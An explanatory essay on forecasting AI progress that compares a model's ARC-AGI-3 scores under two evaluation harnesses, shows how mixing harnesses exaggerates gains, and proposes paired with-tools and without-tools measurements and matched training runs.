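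ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goals by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

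| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, at different levels of reasoning effort. When effort is equal, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Even with the same weights, the gap therefore depends on how much the model reasons, so a later model that reasons longer could narrow it without having absorbed anything.

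Mixing up the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. This comparison implies a gain of 92 points, but the gain with the same harness is 55. The other 37 points come from the change of harness, and a forecaster who included them in the trend would wrongly expect future models to repeat them.

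OpenAI had already shown that the harness mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. This 25-point gap is smaller than Astra's, so there is no sign yet that newer models need this help less. The comparison is rough because Astra was scored on a different set of games.

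Unlike a calculator, the adapter mainly gives the model back its own earlier reasoning. A later model could still learn to do without it by writing notes good enough to replace the lost reasoning, which would raise its Standard score. But Astra's score with the adapter is already almost at the maximum, so any improvement in the Standard score will narrow the gap between the two, whatever caused it. Testing on harder games could show whether the adapter still helps a model that takes better notes.

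### Data that would improve the forecasts

The most useful addition would be two scores for every major release, one with tools and one without, using the same questions and token budget. The few pairs collected earlier come from different tests, so they can't show a trend. ARC Prize has promised to report both harnesses from now on, which will track the gap between harnesses but not the gap between scores with and without tools. METR may skip some models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

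Many agent tasks are impossible without any tools, since a model can't edit a file it can't open. Davidson and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to measure the value of agent harnesses. For these tasks, testers could remove one tool at a time, for example by turning off web search but keeping the command line.

Testing old and new models with old and new tools would also help. The table uses the toy model with new tools worth 10 points each.

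| Model | No tools | Old tools | Old and new tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation 1 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Generation 2 | 45 | 55 | 65 |

With the old tools, the new model scores 5 points higher than the old one, and the new tool adds 10 points to either model's score. Without tools, the new model scores 15 points higher, so the old tools add 10 fewer points to its score than to the old model's. A forecaster who saw only each model's score with its current tools, 50 and 65, could not separate these effects.

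The harness has to stay the same for these comparisons. SWE-bench runs every model with one minimal harness for fairness, but it warns that results from the harness's first and second versions may not be comparable. When a harness changes, testers need to rerun some older models.

Forecasters can tell from paired scores that a gap closed, but they need matched training runs to tell how much of the change came from tool traces. If a matched version of generation 2, trained without the traces, scores 42 on its own instead of 45, the traces account for only 3 of the 10 points by which the gap closed. Other improvements account for the remaining 7, and they may continue after the tool traces run out.

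Matched runs on small models of several sizes could provide a rough estimate of α and show whether it changes with scale.
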